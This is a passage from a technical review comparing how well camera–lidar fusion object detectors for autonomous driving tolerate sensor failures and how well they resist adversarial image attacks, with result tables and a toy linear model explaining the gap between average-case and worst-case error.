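Corrupting the camera images barely affected the two fusion detectors. TransFusion's NDS was 70.9 on clean images and never fell below 70.0. BEVFusion's fell from 71.4 to 67.7 in the worst case, a simulated zoom blur that lowered BEVFormer's from 47.9 to 14.2. Zhu and colleagues also blanked three of the six cameras and scored only objects in the regions where two cameras' views overlap. The fusion detectors' scores again fell only slightly.

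However, their scores were much lower in night scenes. TransFusion's NDS fell from 71.0 by day to 44.7 at night, and BEVFusion's fell from 71.5 to 46.7. Lidar works in the dark, so poor images are probably not the only cause. The night recordings may also contain a different mix of objects.

The first attack changes every pixel by up to a fixed number of brightness levels. Zhu and colleagues calculated which way to change each pixel to increase the detector's error, then took one step in that direction. With a limit of 8 levels out of 255, the fusion detectors BEVFusion and TransFusion lost 10.0 and 2.9 points of NDS, while BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, lost 30.6. Fusion looked like a weaker defence in their later tests.

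They then repeated the attack in ten smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, BEVFusion's NDS fell from 71.4 to 36.1 and TransFusion's from 70.9 to 51.3. The table gives mAP, which shows the damage more clearly because NDS also includes how well the detector describes the objects it still finds. Patch sizes are relative to the object's outline in the image.

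| Camera images | BEVFusion (MIT) | TransFusion | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5 | 67.2 | 37.0 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 63.4 | 65.9 | 16.5 |
| One-step attack, limit 8 | 50.6 | 61.4 | 6.6 |
| Ten-step attack, limit 8 | 7.5 | 28.3 | 0.2 |
| New patch for each object in each frame, 10% | 29.1 | 46.5 | 2.1 |
| One patch per object for a whole scene, 10% | 49.1 | 58.9 | 11.7 |
| One patch per class for the whole dataset, 10% | 61.4 | 65.0 | 8.1 |

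Under the ten-step attack, BEVFusion scored 7.5% mAP even though its lidar data was intact. Park and colleagues measured 58.8% for the same design with all its cameras blank, and the lidar-only version in Cheng and colleagues' comparison scored 57.6%. Even allowing for differences between trained models, attacked images were far worse for BEVFusion than no images. TransFusion also scored lower under attack (28.3%) than with blank cameras (61.6%).

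The ten-step attack lowered BEVFusion's mAP to 30.7% and TransFusion's to 48.7% even when it could change each pixel by at most one brightness level. An attacker couldn't produce these changes with a printed pattern and would have to alter the camera data inside the vehicle, with a new set of changes for each frame.

The one-step results also show how a weak search for attacks can overstate a detector's robustness. BEVFusion's NDS was 58.8 with a limit of 2 levels but 61.4 with a limit of 8. Raising the limit cannot improve the true worst-case score, because every image allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one. Zhu and colleagues think the single large step overshot the most harmful changes.

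### Patches that have to work more than once

The last three rows of the table are the most relevant to printed attacks. When Zhu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every object in every frame, BEVFusion lost more than half of its mAP. It lost 19 points when they used one patch per object for a whole scene, and 7 points when they used one patch per class for the whole dataset. TransFusion lost only 2 points with one patch per class.

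The fusion detectors were thus fairly robust to patterns that had to work across many objects and scenes, while the camera-only BEVFormer fell to 8.1% mAP with one patch per class. For this kind of attack, the results support the claim that fusion detectors are more robust than camera-only ones.

Cheng and colleagues' object patches, by contrast, hid a car from all six fusion detectors over many frames. This is probably partly because they tuned each pattern to one vehicle in one drive, whereas the patches for whole classes had to suit thousands of objects at once.

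The metrics also treat low-scoring boxes differently. A correct box whose score drops from 0.7 to 0.1 falls below Cheng and colleagues' threshold and counts as missed, but in the mAP calculation it still counts as correct and only ranks lower. A patch could therefore cause a system that discards low-scoring boxes to miss many objects, while mAP falls much less.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked the images and lidar points together, testing all sixteen combinations of four perturbation limits for each. BEVFusion was less robust than TransFusion when only the images changed, and more robust when only the lidar points changed. When both changed, BEVFusion tended to do worse. They attribute this to its greater reliance on the images, since TransFusion makes its first proposals from lidar alone.

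The same design feature helped TransFusion when cameras failed, so it may explain good results in both camera-failure and attack tests, at least when an attack spreads over all the images. But it did not protect TransFusion from Cheng and colleagues' object patch, which lowered the target object's score more in TransFusion than in any other fusion detector tested.

### Steadier under corruption and weaker under attack

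Zhu and colleagues found that camera-only detectors that performed better under corruption often performed worse under attack. BEVFormer and DETR3D are useful to compare because both use the same type of ResNet encoder and transformer layers, but only BEVFormer builds a bird's-eye-view grid from the images.

BEVFormer kept an average of 78% of its clean NDS across the 12 corruptions, and DETR3D kept 75%. BEVFormer also did better with three cameras missing. But under the ten-step attack, limited to changes of one brightness level, BEVFormer kept only 24% of its NDS, while DETR3D kept 38%. Two other bird's-eye-view detectors, BEVDet and BEVDepth, generally performed better under blur than FCOS3D, which processes each image separately, but they did far worse than FCOS3D under the same attack.

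To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the attack disturbed the features from BEVFormer's and DETR3D's image encoders. The disturbance was almost equal, so the difference between the detectors had to arise after the encoders. BEVFormer's grid had strong responses where there were no objects, and these became false detections. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a grid covering the whole area around the car gives an attacker many empty cells in which to create false detections.

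This explanation is reasonable, but it rests partly on inspecting example feature maps. The reversal also did not occur in every attack. When each object kept the same patch for a whole scene, BEVFormer again had the higher NDS, 29.0 against 23.2. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its memory of earlier frames, and two detectors did score higher under this type of attack with such a memory than without one.

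The reversal is at most suggestive for fusion detectors, because lidar data could fill in or contradict those empty cells. It does show that a design change can coincide with better tolerance of ordinary faults and worse resistance to attack. We can check whether this happens across fusion detectors by comparing their rankings on fault tolerance and attack resistance.

### Attacks since 2025

Both studies tested detectors published by 2022. In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked a newer fusion detector, DAL, in the CARLA simulator. After a camera-only attack on successive frames, DAL still had an mAP of 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. When they also attached an adversarial object to disturb the lidar, both figures fell to zero.

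They conclude that attacking the images alone is not enough to defeat DAL. That may be true, but they give no score for DAL without an attack, so the size of the loss is unknown. The camera-only BEVDet scored 0.22 and 0.14 in the same simulator without an attack. If DAL's clean scores were similar, the camera attack barely lowered them, and if they were much higher, it lowered them considerably.

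The most careful recent test, *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), includes two of the older detectors. Cui and colleagues digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 metres ahead of the car. In this version of the attack, they optimised only the cone's colours, and its shape and the lidar data did not change. They optimised one colouring each for DeepInteraction, the MIT BEVFusion and BEVFormer, using 265 scenes, and tested it on 86 others.

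| Detector | Clean cone | Random colouring | Optimised colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.028 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.368 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.103 |

The middle column shows a control that the earlier patch results lacked. Cui and colleagues made five random colourings for each detector and adjusted them so that the image differed from the original about as much as it did with the optimised colours. The random colourings did not lower any detector's mean score. DeepInteraction's score therefore fell because of the particular colours chosen, not because the cone looked unusual.

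Of the two fusion detectors, DeepInteraction lost 95% of its score and missed the cone in every placement counted, while BEVFusion lost 17% and missed the cone in 23% of placements. Cui and colleagues had set a higher limit on colour changes for both fusion detectors than for BEVFormer. With the same small limit for all three, scores fell by 76% for DeepInteraction, 15% for BEVFusion and 87% for BEVFormer.

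BEVFusion did much better here than in Cheng and colleagues' test, where its score for the patched car fell by 69%. This result fits better with Zhu and colleagues' finding that patterns reused across the dataset did BEVFusion little harm. Cui and colleagues' search may also have been too short or too restricted to find more harmful colours. They made 20 updates to the colours, each averaged over 53 scenes, and penalised colours that strayed too far from those of a normal cone.

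In a further test, they also changed the cone's shape and swapped in the altered camera and lidar data one at a time. The altered images accounted for most of the attack's effect on DeepInteraction, while the altered lidar data accounted for most of its effect on BEVFusion. The two detectors therefore seem to depend on different sensors for the same cone, although both keep most of their mAP without cameras. All of these tests were digital and used full knowledge of each model, and nobody has yet tested a physical version of the cone with real sensors.

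Cheng, Zhu, Yang, Cui and their colleagues did not attack CMT, MoME or MambaFusion, which did very well in the tests with missing sensors. Other recent work has moved away from camera-only attacks on camera–lidar detectors. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates pedestrian-like objects that mislead both sensors, using only the detectors' final outputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers attacks on one sensor at a time but leaves out lidar.

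## Whether failure tolerance and attack robustness rank detectors alike

If failure tolerance and attack robustness rank detectors alike, an engineer could test several fusion detectors with missing cameras, pick the best one, and expect it to be among the hardest to attack. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran three detectors with missing camera frames, and Cheng and colleagues attacked the same three with patches, so the two rankings can be compared directly.

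| Detector | Retained NDS, missing cameras | Loss of target's score, object patch | Change in mAP, scene patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.985 | 89.2% | +0.1% |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.974 | 69.4% | −37.6% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.842 | 83.3% | +0.1% |

The detector that coped best with missing cameras lost the most to the object patch. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how far two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* detectors, with *d* the difference between a detector's two ranks,

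ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With cameras missing, the detectors rank, from best to worst, TransFusion, BEVFusion, DeepInteraction. Under the object patch, they rank BEVFusion, DeepInteraction, TransFusion. The ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Under the scene patch, TransFusion and DeepInteraction tie for first, and the formula adjusted for ties gives ρ = 0.

Neither figure supports the ranking claim, but three detectors would be too few to establish it anyway. They can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six and have a correlation of −0.5 or lower half the time.

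Park and colleagues tested the same three detectors and the Peking University BEVFusion with every camera blank. Across these four detectors, the correlation is −0.2 for the object patch and 0.1 for the scene patch.

The nuScenes-R results in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* allow one more comparison. With only the front camera working, TransFusion kept 96% of its mAP and PointAugmenting kept 67%. Yet the object patch reduced the target's score more in TransFusion (by 89.2%) than in PointAugmenting (by 75.9%).

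All of these reversals involve TransFusion. Without it, the two BEVFusions and DeepInteraction rank in the same order with blank cameras as under the object patch. Cui and colleagues' traffic cone also harmed DeepInteraction far more than the MIT BEVFusion, as the two detectors' failure tolerance would suggest. TransFusion may be an isolated exception, perhaps because its high tolerance partly reflects how little its cameras add, or it may be one of many. There are too few detectors to tell.

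### The answer depends on which fault and which attack

Missing cameras are one of the ten corruptions in MultiCorrupt. The table gives the correlation between the three detectors' ranking under some of the other corruptions and their ranking under each patch.

| Measure of tolerance | ρ with object patch | ρ with scene patch |
|---|---|---|
| Excess brightness | −1.0 | +0.87 |
| Missing cameras | −0.5 | 0 |
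| Average of all ten corruptions | +0.5 | −0.87 |
| Snow | +1.0 | −0.87 |
| Fewer lidar beams | +1.0 | −0.87 |

Someone who chose the fault after seeing the results could report either perfect agreement or perfect disagreement. The perfect agreement when the fault is fewer lidar beams is probably a coincidence, because the patch attacks only the camera data.

The six fusion detectors also rank differently under the object patch and the scene patch, so no ranking by failure tolerance could match both orders. The MIT BEVFusion lost the least under the object patch and the second most under the scene patch. The correlation between the two attacks is about −0.5, counting the four detectors that the scene patch barely affected as tied. Both sets of results come from the same study, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the disagreement.

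Even two object-patch tests can rank detectors differently. When Zhu and colleagues covered 10% of each object's outline with a new patch in every frame, TransFusion kept 85% of its NDS and the MIT BEVFusion kept 69%. In Cheng and colleagues' test, TransFusion did worse than BEVFusion.

The patches were similar in size, but Cheng and colleagues updated one pattern 1,000 times to hide one car, whereas Zhu and colleagues updated each pattern only 20 times and scored thousands of objects. TransFusion may resist a pattern better after 20 updates than after 1,000, or the one car in Cheng and colleagues' test may have been unusual. These two studies aren't enough to distinguish the explanations.

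### Other reasons to distrust the comparison

The first table compares a score for the whole validation set (6,019 frames) with the confidence in one car (130 frames) and the mAP of one traffic scene (245 frames). A detector's rank could easily change if the attacker chose another car.

The trained weights may also differ. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a clean mAP of 68.7 for the MIT BEVFusion, while Cheng and colleagues quote a published figure of 66.4. The corresponding figures for DeepInteraction are 68.7 and 69.9. These gaps are larger than the effect of missing cameras on some detectors.

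The difference in image encoders is a more serious problem. Of the three detectors, only BEVFusion uses a Swin Transformer, which Cheng and colleagues blame for its weakness to patches on the road. If they are right, the scene-patch column mostly reflects the encoders and is weak evidence about how each network fuses its sensors. If all three had used a ResNet, the scene patch might have harmed none of them, leaving no ranking to compare with failure tolerance.

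The top two detectors, TransFusion and BEVFusion, also differ by only 0.011 in retained NDS in a test that drops camera frames at random. Swapping their ranks would change the object-patch correlation from −0.5 to +0.5. Beemelmanns and colleagues report one score for each condition, with no measure of how much it would vary if they dropped different frames.

### Seven detectors in one study

Zhu and colleagues avoid several of these problems by running the same seven detectors on the same validation set under both corruption and attack. They did not correlate the two sets of results, but their published scores are enough to do so. Tolerance here is each detector's average retained NDS over the 12 image corruptions, and robustness is its retained NDS under attack with patches that cover 10% of the object.

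| Attack | ρ, all seven detectors | ρ, five camera-only detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attack on every pixel, limit 8 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| New patch for each object in each frame | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Patches on objects that two cameras can see | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| One patch per class for the whole dataset | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| One patch per object for a whole scene | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Across all seven detectors, those that tolerate sensor failure better also tend to be more robust to attack, mostly because the two fusion detectors rank above the five camera-only detectors on every measure. Among the camera-only detectors, the correlation between tolerance and robustness is slightly negative for four of the attacks.

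FCOS3D accounts for much of this. It kept only 49% of its NDS under corruption, the lowest share of the seven, but it kept more than any other camera-only detector under the first four attacks in the table.

The last attack differs from the others, with a correlation of 0.70 among five detectors. This is encouraging, but a correlation this high would arise by chance about one time in nine. It may come partly from BEVFormer, the most tolerant camera-only detector, whose use of earlier frames helps against unchanging patches. Failure tolerance and attack robustness may therefore go together for some attacks but not others.

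The study includes only two fusion detectors, so it provides very little evidence about how such detectors rank. TransFusion beats BEVFusion under corruption and under every attack in the table, but two rankings of two detectors would agree by chance half the time.

There is therefore no good evidence that failure tolerance and attack robustness rank detectors alike. The evidence against this is also weak, and the two could be moderately correlated for particular pairs of faults and attacks. But an engineer choosing between two fusion detectors currently has no reason to treat a detector's score with the camera missing as a substitute for an attack test.

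### Fusion can help without the rankings agreeing

The claim that fusion detectors do better than single-sensor ones has more support. Both fusion detectors tested by Zhu and colleagues kept a larger share of their NDS than any camera-only detector, on average over the corruptions and under each of the five attacks. For example, with one patch per class, BEVFusion kept 95% of its NDS and the best camera-only detector kept 59%. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) also found that fusion was usually more robust than single sensors when an attack targeted only one source.

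Fusion detectors may all outperform camera-only ones in both tests because neither a broken camera nor a patch can alter the lidar data. But the fusion detectors that gain most in one test need not gain most in the other, so the two tests could still rank them differently.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit the level claim less well. Their object patch lowered the target's score by an average of 78.6% in the six fusion detectors and by 90.0% in the camera-only BEVFormer. The scene patch barely affected BEVFormer, but it lowered the mAP of the Peking University BEVFusion from far above BEVFormer's to well below it.

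That one result refutes the claim that fusion detectors always do at least as well as single-sensor ones, but they may still tend to do so.

The tendency is also much clearer in comparison with camera-only detectors than with lidar-only ones. Yu and colleagues write that every fusion detector they tested was more robust than single-sensor detectors to faults in either sensor. Their results support this for camera faults, where the camera-only DETR3D retained 0.50 of its mAP and the fusion detectors retained between 0.73 and 0.98. But for lidar faults on nuScenes, the lidar-only CenterPoint retained 0.41 and the fusion detectors between 0.40 and 0.43. TransFusion retained 0.40, so by this measure its cameras gave it no extra protection against lidar faults.

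A camera attack doesn't affect a lidar-only detector, so a fusion detector remains more accurate only if the attack lowers its accuracy by less than the cameras raise it. With one patch per class, the MIT BEVFusion scored 61.4% mAP, above the 57.6% published for its lidar-only version. With one patch per object for a whole scene, it scored 49.1%, well below the lidar-only score. Small gaps between separately trained networks mean little, but this 8.5-point gap is probably real.

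The level claim is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for replacing a camera-only detector with a fusion detector. It gives much less reason to add cameras to a lidar-only detector for security.

### What would settle the ranking claim

No published study appears to have correlated failure tolerance with attack robustness across many camera–lidar detectors. Researchers usually study the two separately. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark for camera-based detectors, distinguishes worst-case performance under attack from average-case performance under natural corruption, and measures only the second. This separation continued in 2026, when Essl and colleagues tested their retrained BEVFusion on sensor faults and Cui and colleagues tested theirs against attacks.

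Two studies of single-sensor models come closer to the comparison needed. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested four camera-only models under one protocol with seven natural corruptions and three attacks, each at three levels of severity. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) tested eight lidar-only detectors under attacks and five common corruptions. It also divided each detector's score under attack by its clean score, so the result is directly comparable with a retained score.

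A decisive experiment would do the same for fusion detectors, with a larger sample. It would need about 30 detectors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level, or about 14 if the true correlation were 0.7. Researchers could produce some of these detectors by retraining published designs, but the analysis would have to account for the fact that variants of one design are not independent.

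Each detector would process the same objects in the same frames, using one set of weights throughout. For every object, the researchers would record whether the detector still finds it in five conditions:

- normal images
- blank images
- images with a common fault, such as blur or dirt on the lens
- a patch with random colours, as a control
- a patch optimised against that detector

The researchers would measure both tolerance and robustness as the share of objects found in normal images that a detector still finds under sensor failure or attack. A confidence threshold of 0.3 may be strict for one detector and lenient for another, so they should set each detector's threshold so that all detectors make the same number of false detections per frame.

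The researchers should run each attack search several times from different starting patterns, continue until further updates stop strengthening the attack, and keep the most harmful result. Otherwise the ranking may partly reflect which detectors are hard to optimise attacks against. They should also rank the detectors separately for object patches, scene patches and any attack on the lidar.

To separate the effect of the encoder from that of the fusion design, a study could train several fusion designs with both a ResNet and a Swin Transformer, and repeat each training run from different random starting weights. If two copies of one design differ by more than 0.011 in retained score, the gap between TransFusion and BEVFusion could be due to chance.

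They would also have to name the main fault and the main attack in advance, because the choice can easily change the answer. Blank cameras and an object patch are sensible choices because both affect the camera and are simple to define. A clearly positive correlation among fusion detectors that share an encoder would support the ranking claim for that fault and attack. An estimate near zero, with an uncertainty range that excludes 0.5, would count strongly against it.

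The computing time required is moderate. At Cheng and colleagues' rate of about 3.1 hours per patch, making one object patch for each of 30 detectors in each of 50 scenes would take roughly 4,650 hours, or ten days on 20 GPUs. Repeated searches would multiply that time, and retraining would add to it.

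## Why low average error can coexist with high worst-case error

TransFusion tolerates blank cameras but misses a car with an adversarial patch, so tolerance of sensor failure does not guarantee robustness to attack. This one counterexample does not explain why the guarantee fails or what a detector would need for it to hold.

Sensor-failure tests and attack tests cover different sets of inputs. For a given object, let *m*(*I*, *L*) be the detector's margin on camera image *I* and lidar scan *L*, defined as the object's detection score minus the detection threshold. The detector finds the object when *m* is positive.

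| Test | What the detector must achieve |
|---|---|
| Missing camera | *m*(*I*₀, *L*) > 0 for the blank image *I*₀ |
| Random noise | *m*(*I* + δ, *L*) > 0 for most changes δ drawn from a fixed distribution |
| Attack | *m*(*I*′, *L*) > 0 for every image *I*′ in the attack set |

Attack robustness therefore implies tolerance of a blank image only if the attacker can produce a blank image, and usually the attacker can't. An attacker with a one-metre patch controls only the pixels that the patch covers, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 can't turn a daylight image black. A detector could resist both attackers perfectly and still fail when its cameras go blank. Robustness to an attacker who can blind the cameras does imply tolerance of a blank image.

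Low average error does not guarantee low worst-case error. A detector can be right on one image and wrong on another, and its average error stays low as long as the failures are rare in the distribution. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^72,000 possible colourings, so even a large family of harmful patterns may have almost no chance of appearing in a random test.

Some researchers use standards between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistic robustness*, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it, requires correct answers for most perturbations rather than all. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) mentions earlier work on a continuum of such standards. These standards suit random faults, where a small remaining risk may be acceptable, but an attacker can deliberately search for the remaining failures.

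### A toy detector with 10,000 camera features

An invented example shows how far apart the three tests can be. Suppose a detector reports an object when this total is above zero:

total = 5 + Σ 0.01 × *x*ᵢ

The lidar supplies the margin of 5, and the camera supplies 10,000 independent features *x*ᵢ, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The camera's contribution averages zero. Its variance is the sum of 10,000 variances of 0.01², so its standard deviation is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The total is usually between 4 and 6 and drops below zero about three times in ten million.

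Now consider three changes to the camera features.

| Change | Typical effect on the total | Object found? |
|---|---|---|
| Set every feature to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Change each feature by 0.1, up or down at random | 0.1 | Yes |
| Lower every feature by 0.1 | 10 | No |

Removing the camera takes away a contribution of about 1 and leaves a total of exactly 5, so this detector would get a perfect retained score. The random changes mostly cancel out, but the chosen changes all lower the total, bringing it to about −5.

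With *n* features of weight *w* and changes of size ε, the two effects are

random changes: *w*ε√*n* = 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1

chosen changes: *w*ε*n* = 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10

The worst-case change in the total is *n*/√*n* = √*n* times the typical change, which is 100 times here. The attacker's advantage comes only from choosing the signs, and it grows with the number of features. An attacker who changed each feature by just 0.01 would move the total as far as losing the whole camera typically does.

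More random testing would not expose the problem. Random changes of 0.1 would cancel a margin of 5 only if at least 7,500 of the 10,000 changes were harmful, and the probability of that is less than 1 in 10^500. A white-box attacker doesn't rely on chance, because they can use the weights to find the harmful direction for each feature.

A patch changes fewer features by larger amounts. If it sets 1,000 features to −1 each, they contribute −10 and the detector misses the object. A random pattern on the same patch would contribute only about 0.32 in either direction. Controlling about 500 features, or 5% of the total, is enough to cancel the lidar's margin.

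The example depends heavily on the random changes being independent. If the changes to any two features had a correlation of only 0.01, their typical effect on the total would be 1 instead of 0.1. This may partly explain why blur often does more harm than noise, since blur changes many pixels in a related way. The weights in the example are also all positive, so a fault that lowered every feature by 0.1 would do as much damage as the attack. In a real network the weights have both signs, and the effects of a uniform change would probably mostly cancel.

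Real detectors show a similar gap. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the MIT BEVFusion lost little of its mAP to random noise but most of it to the ten-step attack. The toy mechanism would produce this result, but the tests don't show that it is the cause.

### Limiting the camera's influence

Suppose the designer limits the camera's contribution to between −3 and 3, replacing any value outside that range with the nearer limit. The total then can't fall below 5 − 3 = 2, so the attack fails, as does every other attack through the camera. On clean data, this would change the camera's contribution only about 0.3% of the time.

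More generally, let *m*₀ be the margin with a blank image, and let *B* be the most by which any image in the attack set can push the margin below *m*₀. Then

margin under attack ≥ *m*₀ − *B*

and the detector is certain to find the object if *m*₀ is greater than *B*. This restores the guarantee, and it gives the missing-camera test a real use, because that test can measure *m*₀. But benchmarks report average scores instead of margins for individual objects, and removing the camera does not measure *B* at all. Without the cap, an attacker who could set every feature in the toy example freely could lower the total by 100.

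Capping the camera's influence also limits how much it can help. If only a few laser points hit a distant bicycle and the lidar's margin is −4, the camera cannot make up the difference, however clear the image is. An object with a lidar margin of 2 is not guaranteed to be detected either, because the camera can still subtract 3. A tighter cap protects more objects but makes the detector more like a lidar-only one.

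A cap is also hard to place in a feature-level fusion network. The camera and lidar features mix, so there is no single camera contribution to limit. This mixing is what let the patches of Cheng and colleagues affect the fused result. The designer would have to limit the camera's combined effect on the final score. Limiting each camera feature separately would not be enough, because small changes to many features can add up. In the toy example, no single feature can change the total by more than 0.02, but there are 10,000 features.

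### Equal accuracy from different divisions of the evidence

In the toy example the two sensors supply separate evidence, but in practice much of their information overlaps. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, used a linear model to show that this overlap does not guarantee protection when one sensor fails. The quantity to be predicted is

*y* = β₁·*z*₁ + β₂·*z*₂ + β₃·*z*₃

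Here *z*₁ is information that only the first sensor provides (colour from a camera, for instance), *z*₂ is information that only the second provides (such as depth from lidar), and *z*₃ is information that both provide. The β's are the true weights. A model that combines the sensors computes

*f* = (β₁·*z*₁ + *g*₁·*z*₃) + (β₂·*z*₂ + *g*₂·*z*₃)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the weights it puts on each sensor's copy of the shared information. On clean data the two copies are identical, so the model is exactly right whenever *g*₁ + *g*₂ = β₃. There are infinitely many ways to satisfy this, and clean accuracy gives training no reason to prefer one of them.

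The choice matters once a sensor goes wrong. If independent noise of variance σ² affects every component of the first sensor's data, the expected squared error is

σ² × (‖β₁‖² + ‖*g*₁‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For noise in the second sensor, β₂ and *g*₂ take their place. If the components of *z* are themselves independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then replacing a sensor's data with zeros gives the same error as noise of variance 1. In this model, therefore, a noise test and a missing-sensor test measure the same thing.

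In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh work out the corresponding result for an attack. The model now predicts only whether *y* is positive or negative, and the attacker may change each component of one sensor's data by up to ε. The most harmful change moves every component against the sign of its weight. For the first sensor, this lowers the margin by

ε × (‖β₁‖₁ + ‖*g*₁‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table gives both kinds of damage for a simple case with β₁ = β₂ = 1, β₃ = 4, σ² = 1 and ε = 1.

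| Shared weight on camera and lidar | Squared error, noise in camera | Squared error, noise in lidar | Margin lost, camera attack | Margin lost, lidar attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 0 | 17 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

All three models are perfect on clean data. The first resembles the fusion detectors that keep most of their mAP without cameras and lose nearly all of it without lidar. Even that model loses some margin to a camera attack, because it depends on information that only the camera provides.

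To find the division that minimises the larger of the two noise errors, write *g*₁ = *t*β₃ and set the two errors equal:

‖β₁‖² + *t*²‖β₃‖² = ‖β₂‖² + (1 − *t*)²‖β₃‖²

*t* = ½ × [1 + (‖β₂‖² − ‖β₁‖²) / ‖β₃‖²]

If *t* falls outside the range from 0 to 1, it is best to take all the shared information from the sensor whose own information carries less weight. Adding noise to both sensors during training instead minimises ‖*g*₁‖² + ‖*g*₂‖², which always splits the shared weight in half. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4, an even split gives errors of 5 and 13, while the best split (3 and 1) gives 10 for both. Kim and Ghosh therefore propose training on noise in one sensor at a time, and tried this on a real detector.

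The two damage formulas also show why the guarantee fails, since one adds up squared weights and the other adds up absolute values. Suppose one camera branch has a single weight of 1 and another has 10,000 weights of 0.01. The squares add up to 1 in both branches, so noise harms both equally, and so does removing the camera. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first branch and 100 in the second. An attack with the same limit on each feature therefore does 100 times as much damage to the second branch, even though the two branches get the same results on both tests of benign failure.

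Even when the two sensors' own information is reasonably balanced, training against simultaneous attacks on both sensors may not give the best protection against an attack on one, contrary to Kim and Ghosh's conclusion. The damage from a simultaneous attack is ε × (‖β₁‖₁ + ‖β₂‖₁ + ‖*g*₁‖₁ + ‖*g*₂‖₁), which is 6 for every row of the table. Training could therefore settle on any row, including one where an attack on a single sensor does damage of 5 when 3 was possible.

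### When random noise does reveal nearby errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes a good argument for the other side, describing errors under random noise and errors under attack as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". The paper studies image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture.

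They start with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Let *d* be the distance from a clean image to the boundary, and add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate μ is Φ(−*d*/σ), so

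*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

If a detector's error rate is 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than the noisy copies used to measure the error rate.

For a linear model, then, a tester can use a noise test to calculate the distance an attacker has to cover. This is consistent with the toy example, which is also linear. When the total is 5, the boundary is at a distance of 5. Noise with σ = 2.15 would cause errors 1% of the time, and the tester could calculate the correct distance from that rate. Noise with σ = 0.1 would cause no errors in 1,000 trials, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, so the tester could only conclude that the distance is at least 0.27.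 Noise tests are most informative when the noise is strong enough to cause failures, so a retained score close to 1 is the least informative result.

Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks, though not linear, came close. For each test image, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images lay near the line the formula predicts. The largest departures came from a classifier trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

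A theorem that holds for any model, linear or not, sets an upper limit on robustness. If the error rate in Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Frequent errors in noise therefore prove that many noisy images are easy to attack, but rare errors do not prove that images are hard to attack, because a region of errors can be very small and still lie close to an image.

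The limit helps catch false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of the defences improved performance in noise.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had earlier proved, in *Robustness of classifiers*, that for a linear classifier on inputs with *n* values, random noise must typically be about √*n* times larger than the smallest harmful change to cause an error. This is the same factor as in the toy example. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary curves only slightly near the image. For the large photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the factor is about 400.

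They also considered an attacker who can combine only *k* randomly chosen directions of change. The factor then falls to √(*n*/*k*). With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs changes only ten times larger than with all of them. Across four networks, the measured values were within 10% of the formula's predictions on average. A patch also restricts the attacker to a small share of the image. The result suggests that this may offer limited protection, although the pixels under a patch are not chosen at random.

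If all detectors had nearly flat boundaries, ranking them by the noise level each could tolerate would also rank them correctly for attacks of limited total size. This would support the ranking claim for this pair of tests. But tolerating a given level of noise would not make a detector safe, because the smallest harmful change could be hundreds of times smaller than that noise. The relation also may not hold for patches, which change a few pixels by a large amount and so move the image much further than the small changes for which the boundary looks flat.

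### Common corruptions and recent tests

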